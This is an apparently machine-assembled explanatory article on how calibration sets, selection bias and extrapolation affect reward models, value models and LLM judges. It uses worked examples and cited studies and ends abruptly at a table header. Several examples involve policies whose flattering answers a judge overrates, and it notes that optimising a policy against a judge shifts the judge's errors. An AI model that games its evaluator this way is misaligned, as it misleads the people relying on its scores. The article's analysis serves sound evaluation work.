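# Calibration set coverage and extrapolation bias in learned reward and value models

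## What is a calibration set, and when does it cover a case?

A learned evaluator is a model trained to give a numerical score to the work of another system, called a policy. The policy might be a chatbot answering questions, a program writing code or a robot choosing its next movement. Developers use evaluators because the judgement they want, such as a specialist's rating of a medical summary or the result of a full run of unit tests, takes too much time or money to obtain for every output. That judgement, treated as the truth, is called the oracle label.

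A calibration set is a limited number of cases that have both an evaluator's score and an oracle label. Without one, the evaluator's scores have no fixed meaning. Most users then want to estimate the policy value, which is the average oracle label that a policy's outputs would receive, to learn whether a new model beats the old one or meets the standard for release. How far they can trust the estimate depends largely on coverage, the extent to which the calibration set contains cases like those the evaluator will score.

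### Reward models, value models and judges

A reward model learns from human feedback which outputs people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training an agent by fitting a reward model to the user's feedback, then using reinforcement learning to find behaviour that the model rewards. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, people can evaluate outcomes more easily than they can produce the right behaviour.

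For language models the feedback is usually a comparison. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a pair from a public dataset: asked for the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that returns a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. They then need an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

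P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts r to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same preference probability, 0.73, as rewards of 102 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. Pairwise data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward or, because the added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Developers often shift the network's outputs to average zero, but this is a convention. Estimating a policy's value on the oracle's scale also requires absolute labels.

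A value model predicts the return, which is the reward still to come from a given state. Developers train it by regression. In the common form that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, training reduces the squared difference between the prediction V(sₜ) and the target rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), where rₜ is the reward just received and γ discounts future reward. One term of that target is the model's own prediction for the next state, so an error at one state passes back to the states before it. Because real rewards enter the regression, a value has a definite level, unlike a Bradley-Terry reward. A value also depends on the policy, just as the same chess position is worth more to a stronger player. A textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this dependence to distinguish value functions from outcome reward models, which score finished answers.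 Developers train outcome reward models offline on fixed labels, and value functions on what the current policy produces.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to give a score or a preference, perhaps with a rubric and a few worked examples. In its basic form, it is not trained on oracle labels for the task, so only the calibration set connects its scores to those labels. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes the usual method, which keeps the judge's weights fixed and uses a small labelled set to learn a lightweight mapping from raw scores to human scores.

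### Ranking, level and calibration

An evaluator can rank outputs correctly and still misstate how good they are. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine a worker with a paralegal background grading five AI-drafted case summaries on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. The worker grades them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, while a judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but three are usable without edits by the worker's grades and none are by the judge's.

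The same thing happens at scale. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings from workers experienced in the relevant occupations. Twenty-five configurations reached a pair accuracy of at least 0.60, counting ties as half, but across all 33, estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. The workers' ratings put it at 61.1%. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge had almost identical pair accuracy (0.595 and 0.596), but their average scores differed by 4.4 points. Each response had only one human rating, so any single disagreement could be the worker's error, but random errors average out and can't explain gaps this large in the mean.

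Matching the average label is a separate and fairly weak property. In the same audit, the average score from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, was only 0.12 points off the workers' mean, but its scores bunched near the threshold and it passed 78.4% of responses. Calibration at each score is a stricter property, which requires that among all cases that receive a prediction v, the average oracle label is v. This guarantees the right average over the same cases. The reverse doesn't hold, because overrating weak outputs can offset underrating strong ones.

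Calibration at each score doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. A predictor that gives every case the overall mean is calibrated and can't order anything. Lyu and Thompson came close to this in practice. Calibration cut the mean bias of every judge with near-complete data to at most 0.003 points, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. (Part of the unexplained variance is noise in the ratings themselves.)

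### Fitting the calibration function

The calibration function f maps a score, alone or with other features, to the expected oracle label. A common way to fit f is isotonic regression, which picks the non-decreasing function that minimizes Σ(Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))², where Yᵢ is the oracle label and Sᵢ is the score for example i.

For example, suppose four cases have scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and oracle labels 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The procedure starts by using each label as its own fitted value. Fitted values must not decrease as the score rises, but here they fall from 0.5 to 0.3 between scores 0.4 and 0.6, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 0.4. The fitted values are now 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, with no decreases left. With more data, the same pooling continues until no decreases remain, and the result is a step function. Each step is the average of the labels in it, so the fitted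 values have the same mean as the labels, here 0.425.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that three language-model jurors scored diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic function for each juror and each criterion, using 300 panel scores of model diagnoses and 30 panel evaluations of ward diagnoses. They note that the calibrated scores had zero mean offset from the panel "by construction". That equality is useful, but it is not evidence about other cases, because the fitting procedure forces it on the labelled ones. The correction also narrowed the range of scores, because it raised all of them on a scale that stops at 5.

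The calibration has to be fitted to the quantity that people will report. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated judges to the mean rating and then counted predictions of 7 or more, the median error in the acceptance share was 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating directly to the probability of acceptance reduced the pooled error to 0.1 points or less, but a constant fitted to the labels, without any judge, did about as well on that total.

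Extra features can help where the score alone misleads. Judges often favour longer responses whatever their quality, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) combines the score with response length into one index, then runs isotonic regression on the ranks of that index. On 4,961 chatbot prompts, adding length raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, but it also slightly raised the typical error in the estimated values, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale of 0 to 1.

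### Coverage of scores, of responses and of policies

Coverage of scores means that the calibration set has labels across the whole range of scores that the new outputs receive, which can be checked by comparing two histograms. Coverage of prompts and responses means that the set contains the same kinds of case, such as legal questions, long proofs, or flattering replies. Coverage of a policy is stricter still. The set must contain outputs like those of the target policy, the one being evaluated, in the proportions in which that policy produces them. The set usually comes from a different system, called the logging policy, whose outputs were available.

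A calibration set can cover the full range of scores and still miss some kinds of prompts and responses, because a score reduces a prompt and its response to one number. Many different responses can share a score of 0.8. The fitted value f(0.8) averages the labels of those in the calibration set (isotonic regression may also include responses with nearby scores). A kind of response that is missing from the set can get the same score but deserve a very different label.

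Familiar prompts do not guarantee coverage either. Landesberg and Narayan stress that a new policy can answer identical prompts in a style that the judge happens to favour. The same score then corresponds to a different expected label, which is a mapping shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relation between case and label does not. Both terms can describe the same event at different levels of detail. If the mix of responses behind a score changes, the expected label for that score changes too, even though the expected label for each response stays the same.

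For reward models, the policy behind the data already matters during training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when human preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that wrote the compared responses, even with unlimited data. The best fit matches each response's average win rate against that policy's other responses, so changing the policy can change the gaps between rewards. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly avoids this dependence in the ideal case, but with finite data it too can depend on which pairs people labelled.

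### The mean-residual identity

How much bias does missing coverage cause? An exact answer takes one line of algebra. Write π′ for the target policy, Y for the oracle label and E for an average over the target policy's outputs. The true policy value is V(π′) = E[Y]. To estimate it, an evaluation team runs the target policy on many prompts, scores the outputs, applies f and averages, which gives V̂(π′) = E[f(S)] apart from sampling noise. The residual is the oracle label minus the calibrated prediction, Y − f(S). Subtracting,

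V(π′) − V̂(π′) = E[Y] − E[f(S)] = E[Y − f(S)].

The error in the estimated policy value equals the target policy's mean residual. The derivation uses only the fact that a difference of averages is the average of the differences, so it holds for any evaluator and any calibration function, including one that uses extra features. Large errors on individual outputs do not affect the estimate if they cancel out. Isotonic regression sets the mean residual to zero on the calibration set, so it is also roughly zero for the logging policy if the set is a fair sample of that policy's outputs. The estimate is accurate if the target policy's mean residual is also close to zero, which can be tested on a small labelled sample of the target policy's outputs.

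Calibration can fail when the labelled answers leave out a kind of answer that the target policy gives. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 both to good plain answers, whose true quality is 0.7, and to answers that flatter the user, whose true quality is 0.5. The logging policy never flatters, so every labelled answer is plain and the fit gives f(0.8) = 0.70. The target policy flatters 40% of the time, and all its answers score 0.8, so its estimated value is 0.70. Its true value is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. The residual is zero on plain answers and −0.2 on flattering ones, so its average under the target policy is −0.08, which equals the true value minus the estimate.

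Coverage of scores is perfect here, since every target answer sits at a score with plenty of labels. Ten thousand more plain answers would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.70. What matters is the share of flattering answers in the calibration set:

| Flattering share of calibration set | f(0.8), the estimated value | True value | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
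| 40% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |

The 50% row contains both kinds of answer, but its estimate is still wrong because the proportions differ from the target's. If f also took as input whether an answer flatters, labels on both kinds would give separate values of 0.7 and 0.5, and the estimate would be right for any mixture.

Rankings can be wrong for the same reason. The error in the estimated difference between two policies is the difference between their mean residuals, so a bias that both share cancels out. If a plain policy has a true and estimated value of 0.65, the evaluator trained on plain answers ranks the flattering policy above it, because it estimates the flattering policy's value at 0.70 when the true value is 0.62.

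Landesberg and Narayan measured mean residuals on real systems. They calibrated a cheap judge on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and applied the calibration to other policies, treating GPT-5's scores as the truth. The calibration held for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and for the original model with a changed system prompt. It failed for a policy that they had instructed to be unhelpful, whose mean residual was −0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. That policy was still correctly ranked last, so only the level of its score was wrong.

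They also estimated how often the original model's answers fell in each target policy's typical region, which holds 90% of that policy's own answers. The figure was 19% for the 405B model and 26% for the unhelpful one. Calibration carried over to the 405B model despite its lower coverage. Unfamiliar responses can cause bias, but only when the evaluator misjudges them on average.

The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. If a judge overrates flattering answers by 0.2 and underrates terse ones by 0.2, its average score is correct for a policy that produces both equally often. If the next version of that policy produces slightly more flattering answers and slightly fewer terse ones, the judge will overrate it.

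## How does the selection of labelled examples bias the calibration?

A team may build its calibration set by labelling answers left over from an old test, sending experts the answers that the evaluator scored low, or relying on user complaints. Each method produces a different mix of cases. The size of the resulting bias, and whether anyone can notice it, depend on what determined the selection: an observed feature of the case, the evaluator's score, the true label, or the raters.

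### Selection on observed features

Suppose that when a judge gives an answer a high score, the answer is correct 95% of the time for easy questions but only 60% of the time for hard ones. If 90% of the high-scored answers in the calibration set are to easy questions, the fitted probability that a high-scored answer is correct is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. If half the high-scored answers in deployment are to hard questions, the true probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, so the calibration overstates it by 0.14.

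Every label in this example is right, and so are the separate rates for easy and hard answers. Only the proportions of easy and hard answers are wrong, which makes this a covariate shift. The team can detect this shift if it also recorded difficulty for the unlabelled answers, because 10% of the labelled answers are hard, compared with 50% in deployment.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed the standard repair, which multiplies each example's contribution to the fit by an importance weight:

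w(x) = p_target(x) / p_labelled(x).

Here x is the difficulty, so easy answers get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and hard ones 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a set of 100 labels, the 90 easy answers have a total weight of 50, as do the 10 hard ones, and the weighted average is 0.775.

The bias is gone, but ten labels now decide half of the result. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, for which Landesberg and Narayan give the formula

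ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 100² / (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²) ≈ 36.

So the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 36 labels. Weighting inflates the variance by a factor of 100/36, or about 2.8. Survey statisticians call this factor Kish's design effect, and *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) uses it for the same purpose. The formula is exact only when all labels are equally noisy. Here, labels for hard answers are noisier (60% correct is closer to a coin toss than 95%), so the true standard error is about 0.078, the same as for 28 labels drawn at random from deployment.

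Weights of this kind can become very unstable when some cases are rare in the labelled set. A compromise, also due to Shimodaira, raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains. In the example it works out as follows, where the last column combines bias and random error:

| λ | Weights (easy, hard) | Estimate | Bias | Effective sample size | Typical total error |
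|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0.915 | +0.14 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 2.24 | 0.863 | +0.09 | 80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.56, 5 | 0.775 | 0 | 36 | 0.08 |

Full weighting performs best here even though it reduces the effective sample size by almost two thirds. With 20 labels instead of 100, the random error would more than double, and the option in the middle row would perform better.

As with the flattering answers earlier, weighting the fit is unnecessary if the calibration function takes the relevant feature as an input and can match the true rate in each group. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, credits this point to Shimodaira too and gives the reason. For each x, the true distribution of the label maximizes the expected log-likelihood, so it also maximizes the average over any mix of x. The team must still average the two fitted values over the deployment mix, which again gives 0.775 with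 the same uncertainty, because the rate for hard answers is still estimated from ten labels. The fit needs weights when the function is too simple to match both rates, as any function of the score alone is here.

With many features, it is not feasible to count the cases in each cell. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes pooling the labelled and target cases, training a classifier to tell which set a case came from, and weighting each case by the classifier's odds that it came from the target set. If the classifier gives a case a 90% chance of coming from the target set, the case's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9, up to a constant factor shared by all cases.

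### The two assumptions behind reweighting

Both repairs depend on two assumptions, which Landesberg and Narayan state for oracle labels. The first is that, among cases with the same prompt, response and score, whether a case gets a label doesn't depend on what the label would be. Statisticians call this "missing at random". It lets the labelled hard answers stand in for the unlabelled ones. The calibration set can't confirm this assumption, because testing it would require the labels that nobody collected.

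The second assumption, positivity, is that every kind of case the calibration will be applied to had some chance of being labelled. A team can partly check this by looking for combinations of features with no labelled examples, but only among the features it recorded.

Effective sample size does not detect a failure of positivity, because it measures only how unevenly the weights are spread over the labels that exist. Suppose the 100 labels contain no hard answers. The weight that hard answers should carry cannot be assigned to any label, so every easy answer gets the same weight and the effective sample size is 100. The estimate is then 0.95, which is further from the truth than the unweighted estimate from the original set.

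Landesberg and Narayan had this problem when they estimated policy values from logged answers alone. They weighted each answer by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. For three of four target policies, the effective sample size was below 1% of the number of logged answers. Smoothing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the estimates still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. This was partly because the log was missing answers that the target policies would give, and partly because the computed probabilities were unreliable. The weights for a copy of the logging policy should all have been close to 1, but its effective sample size was only 26%.

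Longer texts make the second problem worse. In a simulation with exact probabilities and a medium or large difference between policies, the share of logged texts that fell in the target policy's typical region dropped from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. Weighting by a few features, such as topic and difficulty, avoids this drop, but only if those features capture whatever makes the labels differ.

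### Selection on the evaluator's score

Many teams send experts the answers that the judge scored low, because they expect more problems there. If the choice depends only on the score, the labelled answers at each score are a fair sample of all answers with that score. The calibration function is therefore right wherever it has labels, but the plain average of the labels is biased because low-scoring answers are overrepresented.

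Suppose that half of all answers score high and 77.5% of those are correct, while 30% of the low-scored half are correct. The policy value is then 0.5375. A team that labels 80 low-scored answers and 20 high-scored ones gets an average label of 0.395, which is too low. If the team instead estimates the fraction correct at each score and averages those estimates over all the answers, it recovers 0.5375. Adding the mean residual from the labelled set to every score also gives the wrong value, unless the judge's error is the same at every score.

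Selection by score is the easiest kind to detect, because every case has a score, including those without a label. It becomes serious when there is a hard cutoff. If experts never see answers that score above 0.9, positivity fails in that range, and the fitted values there are extrapolations.

### Selection on the outcome

Users report wrong answers far more often than they confirm right ones, so a calibration set built from user reports contains too many failures, which biases the calibration function itself. By Bayes' rule, if wrong answers are three times as likely as correct ones to enter the set, the odds that a labelled answer is correct are one third of the true odds at every score. A score at which 77.5% of answers are correct gets a fitted value of 0.775 / (0.775 + 3 × 0.225) = 0.53. Reweighting on features or scores can't correct this bias, because among answers with the same recorded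 features and score, the labelled ones are still more often wrong.

Labelled answers will have lower scores on average than unlabelled ones, but this doesn't show that the calibration is biased, because a policy of sending low-scored answers to experts produces the same pattern and leaves the calibration function intact. To find out whether selection biased the calibration, someone has to know how the answers were chosen for labelling, or label a random sample.

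Economists face the same problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated it as a case of an omitted variable, and in the working-paper version Heckman applied the idea to a model of women's labour supply. In the terms used here, let quality be Y = βX + U, and let a case get a label when γZ + V > 0. X and Z are recorded features, while U and V are unrecorded influences with mean zero. If U and V are correlated, U no longer averages zero among the labelled cases. With normal errors, and V scaled to variance 1, its average is

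E[U | labelled] = ρσλ, with λ = φ(γZ) / Φ(γZ),

where ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of U, φ is the normal density and Φ(γZ) is the probability that the case gets a label. A regression on the labelled cases leaves out this term, so it credits part of the term's effect to X.

The bias from this term is largest for kinds of case that seldom get labels. Suppose σ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.5, meaning that unusually bad answers tend to attract labels. Cases with a 90% chance of a label have λ = 0.20, so their labels are 0.02 too low on average. The average shortfall is 0.08 at a 50% chance and 0.18 at a 10% chance.

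The lecture slides *Econometrics I 19* describe a two-step correction. The first step is to fit a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) of whether each case has a label, using labelled and unlabelled cases, and compute λ for each case. The second is to regress the labels on X and λ. This handles selection that importance weights can't, but it relies on a strong assumption about unobserved errors. The correction is also fragile when the same features affect both labelling and quality, because λ is then close to a combination of variables already in the regression. Including a variable that affects only labelling, such as how busy the reviewers were that week, makes the result much more credible.

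### Correcting a judge by its error rates

When the judge gives a verdict of pass or fail, selection on the outcome has a simpler remedy. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge's pass rate is

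p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 passes 60% of answers, then θ = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. We estimate the sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ from the calibration set, and the pass rate p from the large unlabelled set.

The correction survives some kinds of selection and fails under others. Keep that judge, in a deployment where half the questions are hard and half the answers are correct at either difficulty. Its sensitivity is 0.9 throughout, but its specificity is 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. With unlimited labels, the two methods would give these estimates of a true value of 0.50:

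| Make-up of the calibration set | Calibration function | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of deployment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% answers that the judge failed | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30% correct answers | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 70% correct answers | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 90% easy questions | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The calibration function uses the share of correct answers among those with a given verdict. Adding more failed answers to the set doesn't change that share, but adding more wrong answers does. Rogan-Gladen uses the share of passes among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, so it is biased by adding failed answers but not by adding wrong ones. The second row shows the risk of sending mostly rejected answers to experts and then applying Rogan-Gladen, which in this case estimates that every answer is correct. In the last row both methods fail because each averages over easy and hard questions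 in the wrong proportions.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the two methods with real judge scores on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had stated a preference. About 51% of the test pairs were positive, meaning the user preferred the first answer. When the calibration sets had 30% and 70% positives, score calibration was off by −0.14 and +0.14, while Rogan-Gladen's average absolute bias stayed below 0.007. When the calibration and test sets had the same share of positives, score calibration was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen.

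Rogan-Gladen is noisier because it reduces a graded score to a yes or no and because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which magnifies sampling error. That denominator averaged 0.41 on the preference data, so an error in the pass rate grew by a factor of 2.4. On a code-correctness task the denominator was 0.05, so an error grew by a factor of 20, which makes the correction useless there.

In the experiment, roughly 70% of the mismatch in the share of positives passed into the calibrated estimate. If random errors stay the same under a shift, the noisier method, Rogan-Gladen, becomes the better choice once the mismatch exceeds 4 or 5 percentage points. This makes a stronger case for Rogan-Gladen than the headline errors suggest, but the experiment's design also favoured it. Landesberg and Narayan varied only the balance of positives and negatives, so the judge's error rates should not have changed.

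Lee and colleagues show the same robustness in a simulation that holds the error rates fixed. They varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75% against a test share of 50%, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased among the five estimators. Their test on real chatbot comparisons used random splits, so it did not measure the effect of shift. In that test, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

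Even with careful labelling, the share of correct answers can shift because the model improves. Suppose a new policy raises the true share in the example from 0.50 to 0.70 and the judge's error rates don't change. The pass rate rises to 0.72, but a calibration function fitted to the old policy's answers gives 0.575, so the estimated gain is 7.5 points instead of 20. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 0.70. It loses this advantage if the new policy also writes in a style that the judge misreads, because the judge's error rates then change. Optimising a policy against the judge tends to change them in this way.

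For known influences such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and then averaging the results. Doing the same with groups based on difficulty would correct the last row of the table. Every group would need both correct and wrong labelled answers, and the denominator for hard questions would be only 0.4, so the hard group would again contribute most of the noise.

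### Selection of raters

An oracle label also depends on who gives it. People recruited through crowdwork sites tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, while the users of a health chatbot may be mostly older women. If the two groups differ in what they find safe or helpful, the calibration function can fit the crowdworkers' ratings perfectly and still give the wrong values for the users, because the bias is in the ratings used as ground truth. This bias can be detected only with records of who rated what, and only for the rater characteristics those records include.

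Discarding answers on which labellers disagree is a less obvious form of this selection. Suppose that two experts check each high-scored answer from the first example and agree on 90% of easy answers but 50% of hard ones. If a team starts with equal numbers of each and keeps only the answers on which the experts agree, 64% of the remaining answers are easy. Even if the share of correct answers within each group stays the same, the fitted value rises from 0.775 to 0.825. Once someone deletes the discarded answers, the loss is no longer visible, and the set looks like an ordinary sample with unusually reliable labels.

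Ratings can also be missing because raters drop out or are excluded. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) points to two public datasets of rated conversations. DICES excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks, and in PRISM, 104 of 1,500 people completed a background survey but rated nothing. If people are more likely to quit when the content is disturbing, the missing ratings are not a random subset.

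To measure the effect, Guerdan and colleagues built tests in which the labelled ratings and the target differed in content, raters and dropout. In the PRISM test, the labelled conversations came from users asked to discuss controversial topics, and the target conversations from users given no such instruction. In the DICES test, the labelled conversations involved one type of harm and the target conversations involved several. In both tests, the rater population shifted from the make-up of the DICES raters towards US census figures. The researchers also simulated a "persona" rating for each case, the kind of score a language model gives when told to answer as a person of a certain age, race or education.

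A weight that corrects for all this has two parts. It is the importance weight of the rater and the content, divided by the probability that such a rater completes such a rating. A combination that is twice as common in the target and yields a rating 80% of the time gets 2/0.8 = 2.5. Guerdan and colleagues use the weights in a doubly robust estimator, which predicts every target rating and then adds the weighted mean residual from the labelled ratings. It is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. Averaged over the test conditions, the results were:

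| Estimator | PRISM error (scale 1–100) | PRISM capture rate | DICES error (scale 1–4) | DICES capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings collected | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| RePPI (residual correction that assumes random sampling) | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The capture rates are for intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On PRISM, a plain average was off by just over one point in a hundred, which many users would accept, but its interval was only 1.5 points wide, so it never contained the true value. Anyone comparing two similar systems would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion.

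Reweighting alone did far worse than no correction on PRISM. The researchers had to estimate the weights from text compressed to 15 numbers, and small probabilities in the denominator make such weights erratic. Their version also doesn't rescale the weights to average 1, so an error in their overall level shifts the whole estimate. Even the doubly robust estimator depended on how they obtained the weights. Learning the numerator and denominator of the weights separately, then dividing, cut its capture rate on DICES from 86% to 32%.

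In a fully synthetic test, the simpler estimators improved as more raters dropped out, because the remaining ratings happened to resemble the target. Two selection biases had cancelled each other out, so correcting only one would have made the estimate worse.

These tests are partly artificial. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM, and most persona ratings were true ratings with noise added, which in many tests left a correlation of 0.6 between the two. When real models played personas on DICES, the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.43, though the doubly robust estimator still beat RePPI with each model. The method also requires that raters with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same content the same way in both populations. A crowdworker and a patient of the same age, race and education may judge medical advice differently, and weights built from those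 characteristics can't correct for that.

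## What does a calibrated evaluator predict where it has no labels?

An evaluator returns a number for every output, including kinds that no expert has rated. Outside the labelled cases, that number depends on the mathematical form of the fitted function, which developers often choose for convenience.

### How calibration functions continue

Suppose a reward model's scores have no upper limit, but no labelled output scores above 0.8. The labels put expected quality at 0.65 for a score of 0.6 and at 0.75 for a score of 0.8. Three common calibration functions can agree on both values and disagree further up:

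| Score | Isotonic | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 (last label) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.98 |

Beyond the labelled range, isotonic regression repeats its last value. Landesberg and Narayan warn that when a policy's scores leave that range, the fit goes flat and the data no longer determine the level of the policy value. A linear function keeps its slope, so at a score of 2.0 it predicts a quality of 1.35, even though the scale ends at 1. A logistic function is linear in the log-odds, so its predictions approach 1 without passing it, but 0.98 is still a very confident prediction for outputs that nobody has checked.

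The value that isotonic regression repeats may also be based on very few labels. In the four-label example earlier, the last fitted value came from a single case. If that label is wrong by 0.3, the prediction for every output with a higher score is also off by 0.3. If those outputs are 20% of what the target policy produces, the estimated policy value is off by 0.06.

### Neural networks far from their data

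Reward and value models are neural networks, whose behaviour outside the data is harder to work out. Networks with ReLU units are the easiest to analyse. Each unit computes max(0, w·x + b), which is zero on one side of a boundary and increases linearly on the other. As the input moves outwards from the origin in a fixed direction, each unit in a network with one hidden layer crosses its boundary at most once. After the last crossing, the network's output is a sum of straight lines, so it is a straight line too.

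This argument does not establish how far out the last crossing lies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The proof covers an idealised network with one hidden layer, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became straight almost immediately outside the training range, and linear regressions on them always had an R² above 0.99.

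As a result, the networks extrapolated badly when the true function was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. They did well on linear functions, but only when the training data surrounded the origin in every direction. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one input constant, the errors were much larger even though the true function was linear. Ordinary linear regression can extrapolate from inputs of one sign because it fits a single slope for each input. A ReLU network can have one slope for positive values and another for negative ones, so it needs data on both sides. Neither method can learn the effect of an input that never varies. If every answer in a reward model's training data is polite, for example, the labels contain no information about how much rudeness should lower the reward.

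The theorem doesn't carry over automatically to the smooth units that developers use in practice, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out. One such unit, GELU, grows like a straight line on one side and fades to zero on the other. This suggests that a GELU network should diverge on one side and flatten on the other, but in the measured case it diverged on both. (A network can contain units that face opposite ways, so some of them grow on each side.)

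Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, can prevent this growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that infinitely wide networks without it can give arbitrarily large predictions outside the training range, but that a single layer normalisation step keeps predictions bounded for any training set, however far the input is from it. Language models contain many normalisation steps, so a reward model built on one is less likely to produce enormous scores, though scores within the bounds can still be badly wrong.

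*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports instead that as inputs move away from the training data, a deep network's predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, that guess is the average training label. An evaluator that behaves this way overrates unfamiliar outputs that are worse than the average training example and underrates those that are better.

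It isn't obvious which of these patterns to expect from a language-model evaluator. No theorem describes a line that runs from a familiar chat prompt out to an unfamiliar legal question, so we have to measure how much accuracy reward models lose on such questions. Value models have a further problem, because their extrapolated predictions can become part of the training targets for other states.

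### Noisy labels and the wrong shape

An extrapolated prediction can be wrong because noise in the labels has tilted the fit, or because the true relation has a different shape from the model. For the first error there is an exact formula. Fit a line to n labels with noise of standard deviation σ. The standard error of the prediction at x₀ is

SE(x₀) = σ √[ 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ],

where x̄ is the average of the labelled xᵢ. The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the second from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more with distance from the centre. With 100 labels at unit spread, the sum in the denominator is 100. The standard error is then 0.10σ at the centre, 0.14σ one unit out and 0.51σ five units out. With 10,000 labels from the same region, it falls to 0.01σ at the centre and 0.05σ five units out. More labels reduce this error everywhere,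 even in places where there are none.

The formula assumes that the truth is a straight line. Suppose instead that x measures how detailed an answer is and that true quality is y = x − 0.5x², so detail helps up to x = 1 and then hurts. If the labels spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is 0.083 + 0.5x. Inside that range its error never exceeds 0.083. At x = 2 it predicts 1.08, but the true quality is 0. With label noise of 0.1, more labels have this effect:

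| Labels between 0 and 1 | Typical prediction at x = 2 | 95% interval | True quality |
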